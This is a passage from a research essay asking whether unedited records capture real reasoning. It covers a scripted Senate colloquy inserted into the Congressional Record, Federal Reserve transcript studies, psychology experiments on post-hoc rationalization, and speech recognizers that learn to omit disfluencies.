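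Whoever wrote the conversation made it sound live. Kyl begins by saying that Graham is also on the floor. Later he says he has "just been handed a memorandum". Senator Sam Brownback breaks in with "If I might interrupt" and agrees with them both. Towards the end, Kyl says that they have nearly used up their "allotted time", although twelve pages earlier the presiding officer had told another senator that there was no time allocation.

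In the conversation, the two senators also settle the disputed question in their own favor. Kyl says the Supreme Court should dismiss Hamdan's case because the Court no longer has jurisdiction, the legal power to decide it. He and Graham even discuss legislative history, the record of a law's passage that courts sometimes use to work out what Congress meant, and Kyl says Justice Antonin Scalia does not read it.

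Other justices might, however. In February 2006 Graham and Kyl filed a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets people outside a case offer arguments, and cited their own exchange as evidence of what Congress had intended. In the passages that SCOTUSblog and Slate quote, they do not say outright that they spoke the words. They argue that the Record is "presumed to reflect live debate" unless there is a bullet or underlining, and their exchange had neither. The Justice Department also relied on the exchange.

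Hamdan's lawyers cited the C-SPAN footage and called the exchange "a single scripted colloquy that never actually took place". SCOTUSblog is not a neutral source, because its founders helped write Hamdan's brief, but Senate officials separately confirmed to Bazelon that someone had inserted the exchange. One of Brownback's aides first told her that the senator had spoken live. When she mentioned the footage, the aide promised to call back and never did. At the end of March, the federal appeals court in Washington refused briefs from Graham, Kyl and Levin in other Guantanamo cases but accepted five from others.

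On 29 June 2006, the Supreme Court held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that it still had jurisdiction and that the military commissions were illegal. On jurisdiction, Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, pointed to the wording that Congress had considered and left out. He addressed the exchange in footnote 10, where, as Bazelon reported in a second article for Slate, he wrote that the two senators' statements "appear to have been inserted into the Congressional Record after the Senate debate", with "after" in italics.

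### Before or after the vote

Accounts differ on when the text was added to the Record. Hamdan's lawyers said it was after the bill had passed, and Dean agrees. The senators pointed out in their brief that the exchange comes before the vote in the printed Record. The exchange starts on page S14260, and the vote is on page S14275.

But the order of the pages does not show when anyone submitted the text. The Congressional Record also places before the vote a separate statement in which Graham comments on the "recently passed" bill, and one in which Senator Hillary Clinton explains why she "voted in favor of it". The exchange itself gives mixed evidence about whether it was written before or after the vote. Its heading is "Comments on final passage", and Kyl calls the act "now-completed", yet Graham wants colleagues to know what "they will be agreeing to".

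The primary record therefore shows where the exchange was printed but not when it arrived. Bazelon says it arrived just before the vote, and so does Ramesh Ponnuru of *National Review*, who criticized the Court's treatment of the senators. Because the two writers were on opposite sides of the dispute, their agreement makes "before" more likely. Stevens's phrase "after the Senate debate" could refer to a time before or after the vote, since the debate ended before the vote.

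Even if the text arrived before the vote, no senator had heard its arguments, so it could hardly have informed colleagues about what they were approving.

### The senators' side

Graham and Kyl said in their brief that the exchange genuinely expressed their understanding of the law, and nothing in these accounts shows that they believed otherwise. The Justice Department added that Graham had been speaking for weeks about the law's effect on existing cases. Bazelon replied that Graham's November remarks never mentioned Hamdan and were much less definite than the exchange.

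In *Senate Floor Statement of Senator Sessions* (2006), Jeff Sessions, a Republican senator from Alabama, accused Hamdan's lawyers of misleading the Court about the nature of the statements on both sides, and referred to a detailed reply that Graham had made in August. Sessions also said that he had not meant to exempt the pending cases when he voted for the act. His statement is some evidence that other senators read the law as Graham and Kyl did, though he made it three months after the ruling.

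Their best argument is that Levin's statement and those supporting it were insertions too. Opinio Juris' *Did SCOTUSBlog Founders Confuse the Supreme Court in Hamdan?* quotes Ponnuru making this objection to footnote 10, where Stevens had also written that everything said in the debate itself supported Levin.

The Record supports his account of 21 December. It has two consecutive speeches by Levin. In the first he congratulates the committee chairman, which fits SCOTUSblog's description of the recording. The second opens with "Mr. President" again and runs for about four pages. Two of its paragraphs appear again, almost word for word, nine pages after it ends, so somebody probably pasted them from a prepared text. Senators Kerry, Feingold, Durbin and Reid also have statements saying that the law does not affect pending cases. None of these is marked with a bullet.

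So Stevens was wrong to treat only one side's December statements as insertions. His broader point holds up better, because Levin had repeatedly given his reading on the Senate floor in the weeks before. The insertions also differed in kind. Levin inserted an undelivered speech, whereas Graham and Kyl inserted a conversation that never took place and then invited a court to presume that it was live.

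Scalia, dissenting, thought it made no difference whether statements were delivered live or inserted, since senators usually speak to an almost empty chamber. He has a point about speeches. A senator who reads a prepared text to empty seats does no more thinking on the spot than one who hands the same text to a clerk. A conversation is different because it appears to show people responding to each other.

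### Imitation deliberation

In one passage, Graham compares the law's effect on existing petitions to transferring a case from one court to another. Kyl replies that it "may not be quite right" to call this a transfer, because the law ends the old cases and creates a much narrower kind of review. Graham agrees, so the script shows a senator making a loose claim and accepting a correction. The script also has hedges. Graham says "I believe that it is paragraph (h)(2)" about a law he had helped write, and at another point he apologizes for wandering off the subject.

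The script contains invented self-repairs and interruptions, whereas European and Japanese editors remove many real self-repairs, and the House leaves out real interruptions by members whom the chair has not recognized. In the earlier notation, where editing turns speech S into a record X, the script is an X with no S. Some deliberation, Z, still took place, because somebody had to work out the legal arguments, and an "I assume" in the script may reflect a real doubt about what the courts would do. But the order in which the two senators raise, correct and accept points need not match the order in which anyone thought of them. Dean supposes that aides wrote the whole script, though he offers no evidence.

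This complicates the second link. A model trained on the exchange would learn to predict the interruption, the correction and the "I believe" just as if they were real. It could learn how people sound when they think together from a text whose conclusion was decided in advance. Adding more hesitant or conversational text to a training collection therefore does not guarantee more examples of real reasoning.

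No one knows how often this happens. Senate staff told Bazelon that colleagues insert statements as "live" all the time, but the Senate's historians could not recall another case quite like this one. Gao and colleagues left the Congressional Record out of the Pile, so models trained only on the Pile would not have learned from the Record directly.

Where senators and House members do mark unspoken text, the marks may not survive conversion to plain text. The front page of the Congressional Record for 4 November 2005 explains what the bullet means, but in text extracted from that issue the bullet has become "∑". In a text version of Amer's guide, it is an exclamation mark in parentheses. The bullet is missing from the plain-text rule book of the U.S. House of Representatives, so the rule that introduces it breaks off at "i.e.,". A model could in principle learn that "∑" marks an unspoken speech,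 but not if the symbol changes from file to file or disappears.

Typefaces are harder to preserve, because plain text has none. The Record sets members' own words in 8-point type and the letters they insert in 7-point type, but the two look identical in text extracted from the pages for 21 December. The House's typeface for unspoken remarks would also disappear unless the conversion software added a label. These files show how the marks can get lost, though developers may convert their training data differently. Better conversion would not help with the Kyl and Graham exchange, which had no mark to preserve. A careful reader might wonder about the "allotted time", but would need the C-SPAN recording to be sure that nobody spoke.

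## What word-for-word records capture: Federal Reserve transcripts and experiments on stated reasons

Training language models on unedited records instead of edited ones would show them more of how people reach conclusions only if people deliberate openly when someone is keeping a record, and if the reasons they give are the ones that moved them. The US Federal Reserve offers an unusual test of whether being on the record changes how people deliberate, because members of its rate-setting committee went years without knowing that anyone kept transcripts. Psychologists have tested people's stated reasons in experiments, and the results are less encouraging.

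### Minutes and transcripts of the same meetings

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US monetary policy, mainly by choosing a target for a short-term interest rate. The Federal Reserve's seven governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks all join the committee's discussions, but only twelve of them vote at any one meeting.

Three weeks after each decision, the committee publishes minutes that summarize the discussion and explain its reasoning. The transcript follows about five years later. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, staff produce it from an audio recording, edit it "lightly" to help readers, and let participants check it for accuracy. The transcript is therefore much closer to a word-for-word record than the minutes, but not quite one. In transcripts from before 1994, staff sometimes added words "to complete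 a speaker's apparent thought". Icelandic and Danish parliamentary editors make similar guesses, but the Fed puts its additions in brackets.

The minutes leave out information that matters for later decisions. *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull, 2022) compared how well the minutes and transcripts predict future policy, measuring how strongly the committee and its chair leaned towards higher interest rates and how much members agreed with one another. The transcripts were more informative than the minutes.

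Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues (2023) estimated how much better financial markets could have predicted interest rates if they had seen the transcripts and the staff's economic analysis immediately. Looking six months ahead during the recessions of 2001 and 2008, markets could have predicted up to 1.25 percentage points of additional rate cuts. Some of that improvement may come from the staff analysis rather than from anything members said. Markets could also predict a decision better without understanding the reasoning behind it. For example, a gloomy forecast omitted from the minutes would help a trader guess the next rate cut, even if the transcript didn't show how members weighed it.

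Official votes also hide disagreement. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) coded what members said about Chairman Alan Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997. According to her corrected figures, voting members spoke against his interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time but cast only 7.5% of their votes against it. Members without a vote disagreed aloud 19.3% of the time. (Her original figures of 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters were wrong.) Meade suggests that members may have chosen not to dissent over small disagreements, or felt that they should support a chairman who had to defend the decision before Congress. A member who argued for a higher rate and then voted with Greenspan appears in the voting record as a supporter, and only the transcript shows the objection.

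### How members learned about the transcripts

Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing a nearly verbatim transcript, and they kept a copy in the archives.

Representative Henry Gonzalez, chair of the House Banking Committee, had been pressing the Fed to disclose more. Most FOMC members learned of the archive during a conference call on 15 October 1993, according to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018). Four days later, 16 Fed officials testified before Gonzalez's committee and none mentioned the transcripts, the Texas Observer (1994) reported. According to *Look Who's Talking Too*, an article critical of the Fed, Greenspan acknowledged the taping but said the tapes were then recorded over. As the pressure grew,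 the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It formally extended the policy to future meetings in February 1995, though members had considered this very likely since late 1993.

Economists treat this as a natural experiment, an event they did not arrange but that separates cases much as an experiment would. Many of the same people kept doing the same job but now expected outsiders to read what they said. The separation is imperfect. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, note that two members had learned of the archive some months earlier, and that a third later testified to having known since 1989. If those three were already speaking more carefully, the change after 1993 would look smaller than it was.

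Greenspan had warned Congress that the committee could not work well if members had to worry about the release of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". He feared that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". A model would have to be trained on such half-formed notions to learn how people reach a conclusion.

### Voiced dissent before and after 1993

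In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested whether members became more reluctant to disagree. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others gave their views, and then the committee voted. Using Meade's coding of 72 meetings, Meade and Stasavage compared how often members spoke against the proposal before and after 1993. Members objected less often once they knew about the transcripts, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

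The raw counts come from *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007), which uses the same data for voting members and leaves out 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 (14.8%) | 27 (8.4%) |
| Dissenting votes | 35 (10.8%) | 13 (4.1%) |
| Voiced dissent, then a vote for the chair's proposal | 27 | 16 |

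Voiced dissent fell by over 40%, but dissenting votes fell by over 60%. The Fed published votes throughout the period, so the release of transcripts should not have affected them, and something else must have changed as well. Perhaps economic conditions required fewer hard choices, although Swank and colleagues count more meetings with unexpected policy shifts after 1993 than before. New members with different views had also joined. Meade and Stasavage report that the release had no effect on votes after accounting for other influences, which supports their reading. Still, the fall in voiced dissent shown in the table probably overstates the effect of publicity.

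Iaryczower and colleagues found similar evidence in a longer data set of 5,570 policy recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Under secrecy, the average governor's recommendation differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point in 29% of cases. That share fell by about ten percentage points after 1993, while the regional presidents' share fell by less than half as much. However, their model implies that publicity improved members' recommendations overall, largely because members held back their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased. So the recommendations may have improved while revealing less about what members privately thought.

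### How members' speech changed

Hansen and colleagues looked beyond dissent to the way members talked. They split each meeting into a discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, and a discussion of interest rate policy, in which they have to respond to the chair's proposal. For the 19 members serving when the archive came to light, they compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after.

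| Average change per member | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (not significant) | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% (not significant) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke at greater length but less often, and they asked far fewer questions, as one would expect if they had begun to read out statements. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, describes this change in a passage that Swank and colleagues quote. He had heard that presentations used to be more spontaneous. By his time, most members wrote their remarks down and read them so that they would seem "coherent and graceful" five years later, and he soon did the same.

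Editing could account for part of the table, though. The Fed changed its approach to editing transcripts after 1993, and Hansen and colleagues point out that staff may have removed small interjections. This would reduce the count of statements even if members talked exactly as before. To get around the problem, they compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to build and should react more strongly to publicity. Their equation is

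yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η Eᵢₜ + φ (Tₜ × Eᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is, for example, the number of questions that member i asked at meeting t. The term αᵢ captures the member's usual habits, and δₜ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting. Eᵢₜ is the member's years of experience, Tₜ is 1 after November 1993 and 0 before, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained. The number of interest is φ, which measures how the effect of experience changed when members learned of the transcripts. Editing that trimmed everybody's remarks equally would end up in δₜ, so it could not affect φ.

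New members reacted more strongly than experienced ones. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, a new member reduced questions in the policy discussion by an additional 52% of the earlier average, and statements by an additional 34%. New members also cited more numbers in both discussions, and they raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion but a narrower range in the policy discussion. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990.

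The evidence that newcomers conformed is weaker than the evidence that they talked differently. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate that member's probability of dissent. The average probability did not change significantly after 1993, although newcomers became less likely to dissent relative to veterans. That relative decline was not statistically significant when dissent was measured with Meade and Stasavage's direct coding.

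Publicity also seems to have made members prepare better. After 1993, other members, and Greenspan in particular, were more likely to take up topics that newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the newcomers had more useful things to say, and conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. The change may have been good for monetary policy. But members prepare before the meeting, and the transcripts record only the result. The later transcripts therefore contain better arguments and less of the discussion in which people test them.

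### Deliberation before the meeting

Greenspan had predicted that members would start settling matters one-to-one before the formal meeting, and Meyer confirms that they did. In his early years at the Fed, Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Later the governors discussed it the day before at their own board meeting, which the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer describes that discussion as "a much truer give-and-take" than the committee meeting.

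In Swank and colleagues' counts, governors' voiced dissents fell from 17 to 5 after 1993, while presidents' fell only from 31 to 22. This would fit governors having moved their disagreements to unrecorded meetings. But Meyer joined only in 1996, so his account cannot show whether the private talks began or grew because of the transcripts.

The Bank of England divides its meetings in a similar way. Members debate freely on the first day and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second, and the Bank releases transcripts of only the second day. *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in a study of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, which began to name speakers in its minutes in June 2007. After the change, Riksbank members explained their views more fully,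 interacted less and referred more often to their own earlier positions. By the study's counts, the minutes contain about 18 separate contributions per meeting before the change and about 14 after it. Some of the difference may lie in how staff wrote the minutes, since they are not transcripts.

The same study cites a confidential survey of current and former Riksbank board members, which found that members were very rarely unsure before a meeting how they would vote and very rarely changed their minds during it. They had already spent weeks discussing forecasts with staff and each other. Even a flawless recording of the final meeting would therefore mostly show members giving reasons for decisions they had already made.

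These reasons could still be the real ones, since someone who decides on Monday because inflation is rising can truthfully say so on Wednesday. But people who expect their words to be published may write out their remarks in advance or argue outside the meeting. Even in private, people may not know what led them to a decision, so the reasons they give may be wrong.

### Reasons that did not cause the choice

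Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans investigated that knowledge in *Dual Processes in Reasoning?* (1975), using a puzzle about four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, say, B, G, 3 and 7. The rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other." People must choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is B and 7, because only a B with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose B alone or B and 3.

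Wason and Evans also used a negative version: "If there is a B on one side, there is not a 3 on the other." A B paired with a 3 would break this rule, so the right cards to pick are B and 3, and most people picked them. People seem to simply pick the cards that the rule mentions, which happens to work for the negative version.

The participants also wrote down their reasons. On the negative version, they typically explained, correctly, that a B on the back of the 3 would prove the rule false, but on the ordinary version they explained that it would prove the rule true. People who had just given the correct explanation then made the usual mistake on the ordinary version. If they had chosen their cards by looking for ways to prove the rule false, they should have seen why the 7 needed turning over. Wason and Evans concluded that people chose their cards first and then found reasons to fit.

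The negative rule does name the combination that would break it, so some participants may have reasoned their way to the answer but failed to see how the same idea applied to a harder case. In a follow-up, *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task* (1976), Evans and Wason told people which cards were supposedly correct and asked them to explain why. The answers differed between groups, and most were wrong. People readily justified whatever answer they were given and felt confident about it. This shows that people can easily justify an answer they did not work out, but not how often they explain their own answers this way.

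Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered many such cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

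In another study, people memorized pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those whose list included "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they did something, they often consult a general theory of why people do such things. Outsiders who only read about an experiment tended to guess the same influences that participants reported. On this account, a participant's report does not come from observing the decision, though it can be right if the theory happens to fit.

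Critics thought this went too far. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that researchers found these influences by comparing groups, whereas each participant saw only her own case. A woman who says "Tide" cannot know what she would have said after learning a different list. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and kept preferring the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse. If so, position affected only the order of the comparisons. The shoppers could then truthfully deny that they chose a pair for being on the right, though they would still have been wrong to say that it had a better knit.

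Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided Smith and Miller's objection by asking people to explain a choice they had not made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), 120 participants were shown 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one.

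Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of 354 trials. Including trials in which they said afterwards that they had suspected something, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. In the remaining trials, they explained why they had picked a face they had actually rejected seconds earlier. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. The researchers compared these explanations with those for unswapped photographs and found no clear differences in how detailed, emotional or certain they were. A person or a language model with only the transcript would struggle to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

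The similarity does not prove that the ordinary explanations were also invented, because a true reason and a false one can sound alike. The results also warrant caution because the choices were between strangers' faces and had no consequences, so many preferences were probably weak. Some participants may have noticed the swap but felt too awkward to mention it. Others may have forgotten which face they chose, which is a failure of memory rather than of insight into their reasons.

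How the experimenter asks also makes a large difference. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but on some trials an interviewer first helped participants recall, step by step, how they had made the choice. On those trials, participants detected 80% of the swaps. People may therefore have more access to their decisions than their first answer to "why?" suggests, but official records and most everyday conversations contain that first answer.

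### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a related distinction in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and the later book *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. Someone working out 14 × 25 aloud might say, "Ten twenty-fives, 250, four more is a hundred, 350." She is voicing each result as she reaches it, without explaining it. If someone asks her an hour later how she did it, she may mistakenly describe the method she learned at school. A language model has similarly given a mistaken account of its own arithmetic.

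On this view, Nisbett and Wilson asked many of their participants an unfair question, because they asked people to explain their actions afterward, often about an influence they had never paid attention to. Ericsson and Simon recommended having people speak during the task and telling them not to explain or justify themselves, since working out an explanation can change how a person solves the problem.

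In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 comparisons between people who spoke while working and people who worked in silence. They found that simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), although it took longer. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change performance, usually for the better. This supports the advice to keep thinking aloud separate from explaining, but it does not show that the spoken thoughts are complete. Ericsson and Simon accepted that practiced steps can happen too quickly for a person to notice them.

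Thinking aloud doesn't rule out rationalization either. For *Think-Aloud Protocols and the Selection Task* (2005), Erica Lucas and Linden Ball had people solve Wason's card puzzle aloud. Participants talked more about what might be on the back of the cards they chose than of the cards they rejected. This fits Evans's theory that people are drawn to certain cards at once and then use their reasoning to justify choosing them. Still, the recordings preserve evidence of this that a tidy written explanation would have lost, such as the lack of any sign that people seriously considered the cards they rejected.

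### Editing and explaining afterwards

The participants in these experiments produced the misleading reasons themselves, so even a perfect word-for-word transcript of the stocking study would show shoppers praising the knit of one pair over another identical pair. If models learn to rationalize from human text, they could therefore learn it from ordinary speech as well as from edited records. Ordinary speech is probably the larger source, because people explain past choices in interviews, reviews and online arguments, while parliamentary records make up a very small part of the training data.

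If, as Nisbett and Wilson suggest, people explain their choices with reasons that generally sound plausible, a model could learn a lot from those explanations about which reasons sound plausible. It could learn that people like stockings for the knit, but it would hardly ever learn that they choose the pair on the right.

This makes the first link less important than it seemed. Unedited transcripts would give models more examples of people correcting themselves and expressing doubt, but few additional cases in which the stated reasons are known to have produced the conclusion. Records of people thinking aloud come closer to providing such cases, because people speak before they know the answer.

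Researchers could separate the effect of editing from the effect of explaining afterwards by training similar models on three accounts of the same problems: polished explanations, word-for-word transcripts of people explaining their answers afterwards, and transcripts of people thinking aloud. If editing is the main cause of unfaithful reasoning, both kinds of transcript should lead to more faithful reasoning than the polished explanations. If explaining afterwards is the main cause, only the think-aloud transcripts should help. Enough think-aloud transcripts would be hard to find, because people rarely think aloud for long unless a researcher has asked them to.

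## Speech recognizers trained on edited transcripts

A speech recognizer learns from many pairs of recordings and transcripts to predict the text of a recording. Researchers score it by its error rate, the edit distance between its output and a reference transcript divided by the reference's length. They count both in words, or in characters for Japanese.

If editors have cleaned the training transcripts, the recognizer is given audio of "forty, no, sorry, fourteen" but must predict only "14". Researchers can compare its output with both the recording and the edited transcript to see whether it has learned to edit. This directly tests the second link, that models pick up what the records show.

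### Two recognizers for the Japanese Diet

Researchers at Kyoto University and the company NTT built the software that has drafted the record of Japan's House of Representatives since 2011. They wanted it to write down exactly what members said, but according to Kawahara (2012), in *Transcription System Using Automatic Speech Recognition for the Japanese Parliament (Diet)*, they had word-for-word transcripts for only 200 hours of speech. The House produces about 1,200 hours of recordings and 15 million words of official record every year. The researchers therefore treated speech and record as two languages and used a translation model to estimate how members talk from what the record prints. With S for speech and X for the record, as before, the estimate comes from Bayes' rule:

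p(S) = p(X) · p(S | X) / p(X | S)

They applied this to counts of short phrases. Suppose the records contain "bridge cost" 1,000 times, and the word-for-word transcripts suggest that speakers say "um" between the two words 5% of the time. Editors always delete "um", so p(X | S) is 1, and the model gains 50 instances of "bridge um cost".

This gives a good picture of how members talk in general, but it can't recover a particular speech without the recording, because the "um" could have gone almost anywhere. When the recognizer processed the recording of each speaker's turn using a model built from the record of that turn, it got 94.3% of the characters right, compared with 83.1% for the ordinary recognizer.

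The software could remove fillers from its drafts, but human reporters had to do the rest of the editing. In 2011, it got 89.8% of the characters in the official record right.

Mimura and Kawahara (2023), in *End-to-End Generation of Written-style Transcript of Speech from Parliamentary Meetings*, trained a single network to turn speech directly into the text of the official record, using 708 hours of speech from 208 meetings. Its error rate against the record was 7.8% on about 20 hours of speech from five later committee meetings. A flawless word-for-word transcript would have had an error rate above 17%, because the editors changed that much of the text, counting punctuation. The network must therefore have learned a good deal of the editing.

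For comparison, the researchers built a two-step system that transcribed the speech and then cleaned up the text, which had an error rate of 11.0%. They also marked each change the human editors had made and checked whether the systems made it too. Excluding punctuation, the single network reproduced 80.2% of the changes, though its success varied by type of change.

| What the editors did | Share that the single network reproduced |
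|---|---|
| Deleted the abandoned part of a self-repair, or a repeat | 79.9% |
| Deleted fillers and spoken phrase endings | High |
| Replaced colloquial wording | Very high |
| Restored particles (short grammatical words) that the speaker dropped | Fair |
| Deleted other unnecessary words | Lower |
| Corrected wrong particles, or slips the speaker didn't notice | Very low |
| Reordered words | Very low |

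The two-step system removed only 52.4% of the self-repairs and repeats. Mimura and Kawahara suggest that the sound of speech helps show where a speaker breaks off. The two-step system edits its own draft transcript, which probably contains more recognition errors in those places.

The network had learned to remove self-repairs, but it did worst where editors have to know what the speaker meant. One member said "kumichō", the head of a group or gang, instead of "shuchō", the head of a local government. Editors fix such slips, but the network seldom did. It also often failed to delete "yahari" ("after all") when a member said it out of habit, because the word is meaningful in other contexts. Hansard reporters face the same problem with "I think", which can be either a habit of speech or a meaningful phrase.

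The network learned to edit more accurately when it also trained on word-for-word transcripts. Its error rate was 9.6% when it trained only on the official record, and 7.8% when the researchers added word-for-word transcripts that software had reconstructed from the recordings. During training, a label marked which style the network should produce, so the same network can also write word-for-word transcripts. In one example, a member discussing farmers interrupts himself with a phrase that means roughly "what would you call it". When the label is set to the written style, the network's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each moment of the recording, skip the phrase.

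### What Whisper leaves out

OpenAI trained Whisper, its widely used recognizer, on a much less uniform collection of 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Whisper learned to predict the text of those transcripts with little standardization (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). OpenAI has not released the collection, so outsiders cannot count how many transcripts omit fillers and repeats.

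Early versions of Whisper wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, an error that clearly came from the transcripts. Many transcripts print the speaker's name, but a listener can rarely work it out from 30 seconds of audio. Radford and colleagues removed the error by briefly training Whisper on transcripts without names.

*CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) measured Whisper's omissions, then retrained the model on transcripts that keep fillers and tested both versions on the AMI meeting recordings and the TED-LIUM talks.

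| | Whisper | CrisperWhisper |
|---|---|---|
| AMI: word error rate | 16.82% | 9.72% |
| AMI: omitted words | 11.77% | 2.26% |
| TED-LIUM: word error rate | 4.01% | 3.26% |
| TED-LIUM: omitted words | 3.08% | 0.75% |

Omissions made up 70% of Whisper's errors on AMI, though some may have been ordinary words it failed to recognize. The retraining barely changed accuracy on clean, read speech. However, CrisperWhisper also trained on other AMI meetings, so part of its improvement on AMI may come from learning that collection's conventions.

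A later experiment shows more clearly how the mix of transcripts affects the output. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) retrained a smaller Whisper model several times, varying the share of word-for-word transcripts from 0 to 100%. They scored each version on how well it transcribed disfluencies such as fillers, repeats and cut-off words, with 100 meaning that it included every one and added none that weren't spoken. The model scored only 2 when 10% of the transcripts were word-for-word, and it transcribed disfluencies inconsistently when the share was between 15% and 85%. But when the researchers labeled each transcript as word-for-word or cleaned, the model scored around 80 even with the 10% mix.

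They also froze all 764 million of the model's existing parameters and trained only 27 new labels and symbols. The score rose from 12 to 53 in English and from 10 to 79 in German, although all the word-for-word training data was in English. Whisper could already detect much of what it left out, and a different starting label was enough to make it transcribe more of that speech.

### Where current recognizers stand

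Wagner and colleagues also compared several recognizers on English recordings of a speaker reading conversational transcripts aloud, using the same 100-point score.

| Recognizer | All disfluencies | Fillers | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (medium) | 12.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B | 19.9 | 24.2 | 30.4 |
| CrisperWhisper | 73.2 | 81.7 | 68.0 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | 85.8 | 92.5 | 84.8 |
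| Reverb | 86.3 | 93.3 | 86.5 |
| Wagner and colleagues' 2026 model | 90.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 |

Spontaneous speech is harder to transcribe. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) tested CrisperWhisper on conversations with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. It correctly transcribed 93% of fillers and 73–78% of the phrases that speakers repeated or broke off, but only 30–56% of the repeated or broken-off single words and parts of words. Retraining had therefore restored fillers such as "um" more reliably than the broken-off words that often come with a self-repair.

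Some new recognizers still omit nearly all fillers. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR wrote only 6.6% of the fillers in a set of AMI meetings. To test whether it had missed the rest, Kim looked at 490 places where a speaker said "uh" or "um" before another word, and checked whether each of the recognizer's 28 successive processing layers ranked the filler above the next word. At layer 17, the filler ranked higher in 81% of the places. This fell to 19% by layer 23 and was 29% at the last layer. So in most cases the filler ranked above the next word partway through the computation but below it by the end.

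Kim then used Qwen3-ASR's internal activity to put fillers back into the transcript without changing any other word. This raised the share of spoken fillers that appeared in the transcript from 6.6% to 74.0%, and 93.3% of the fillers in the new transcript were correct. The method did not work for other disfluencies. When a speaker broke off a word, the first piece of text Qwen3-ASR produced for it usually already belonged to a complete word, such as "probably". Of 511 repeats, Kim could recover at most three without also adding a false one. Kim therefore recovered mostly fillers, which reveal little about reasoning.

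Edited training data may not be the only cause of these omissions. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 recognizers on stuttered speech against both word-for-word and cleaned transcripts. Two NVIDIA recognizers trained on largely the same data gave opposite results. One predicts text from the sound alone, while the other also uses its own earlier output.

| | Error against word-for-word transcript | Error against cleaned transcript |
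|---|---|---|
| Uses sound alone | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Also uses its earlier text | 28.3% | 23.8% |

Toyin and colleagues suggest that using its earlier text helps a recognizer smooth over unclear or repeated sounds. The pattern isn't uniform, since another NVIDIA model that uses sound alone did about equally well on both references. But the Diet experiments are consistent with the suggestion. A network that used its earlier text could learn the official record's style without word-for-word transcripts, while one that predicted text from sound alone could not learn it at all until Mimura and Kawahara gave it those transcripts too.

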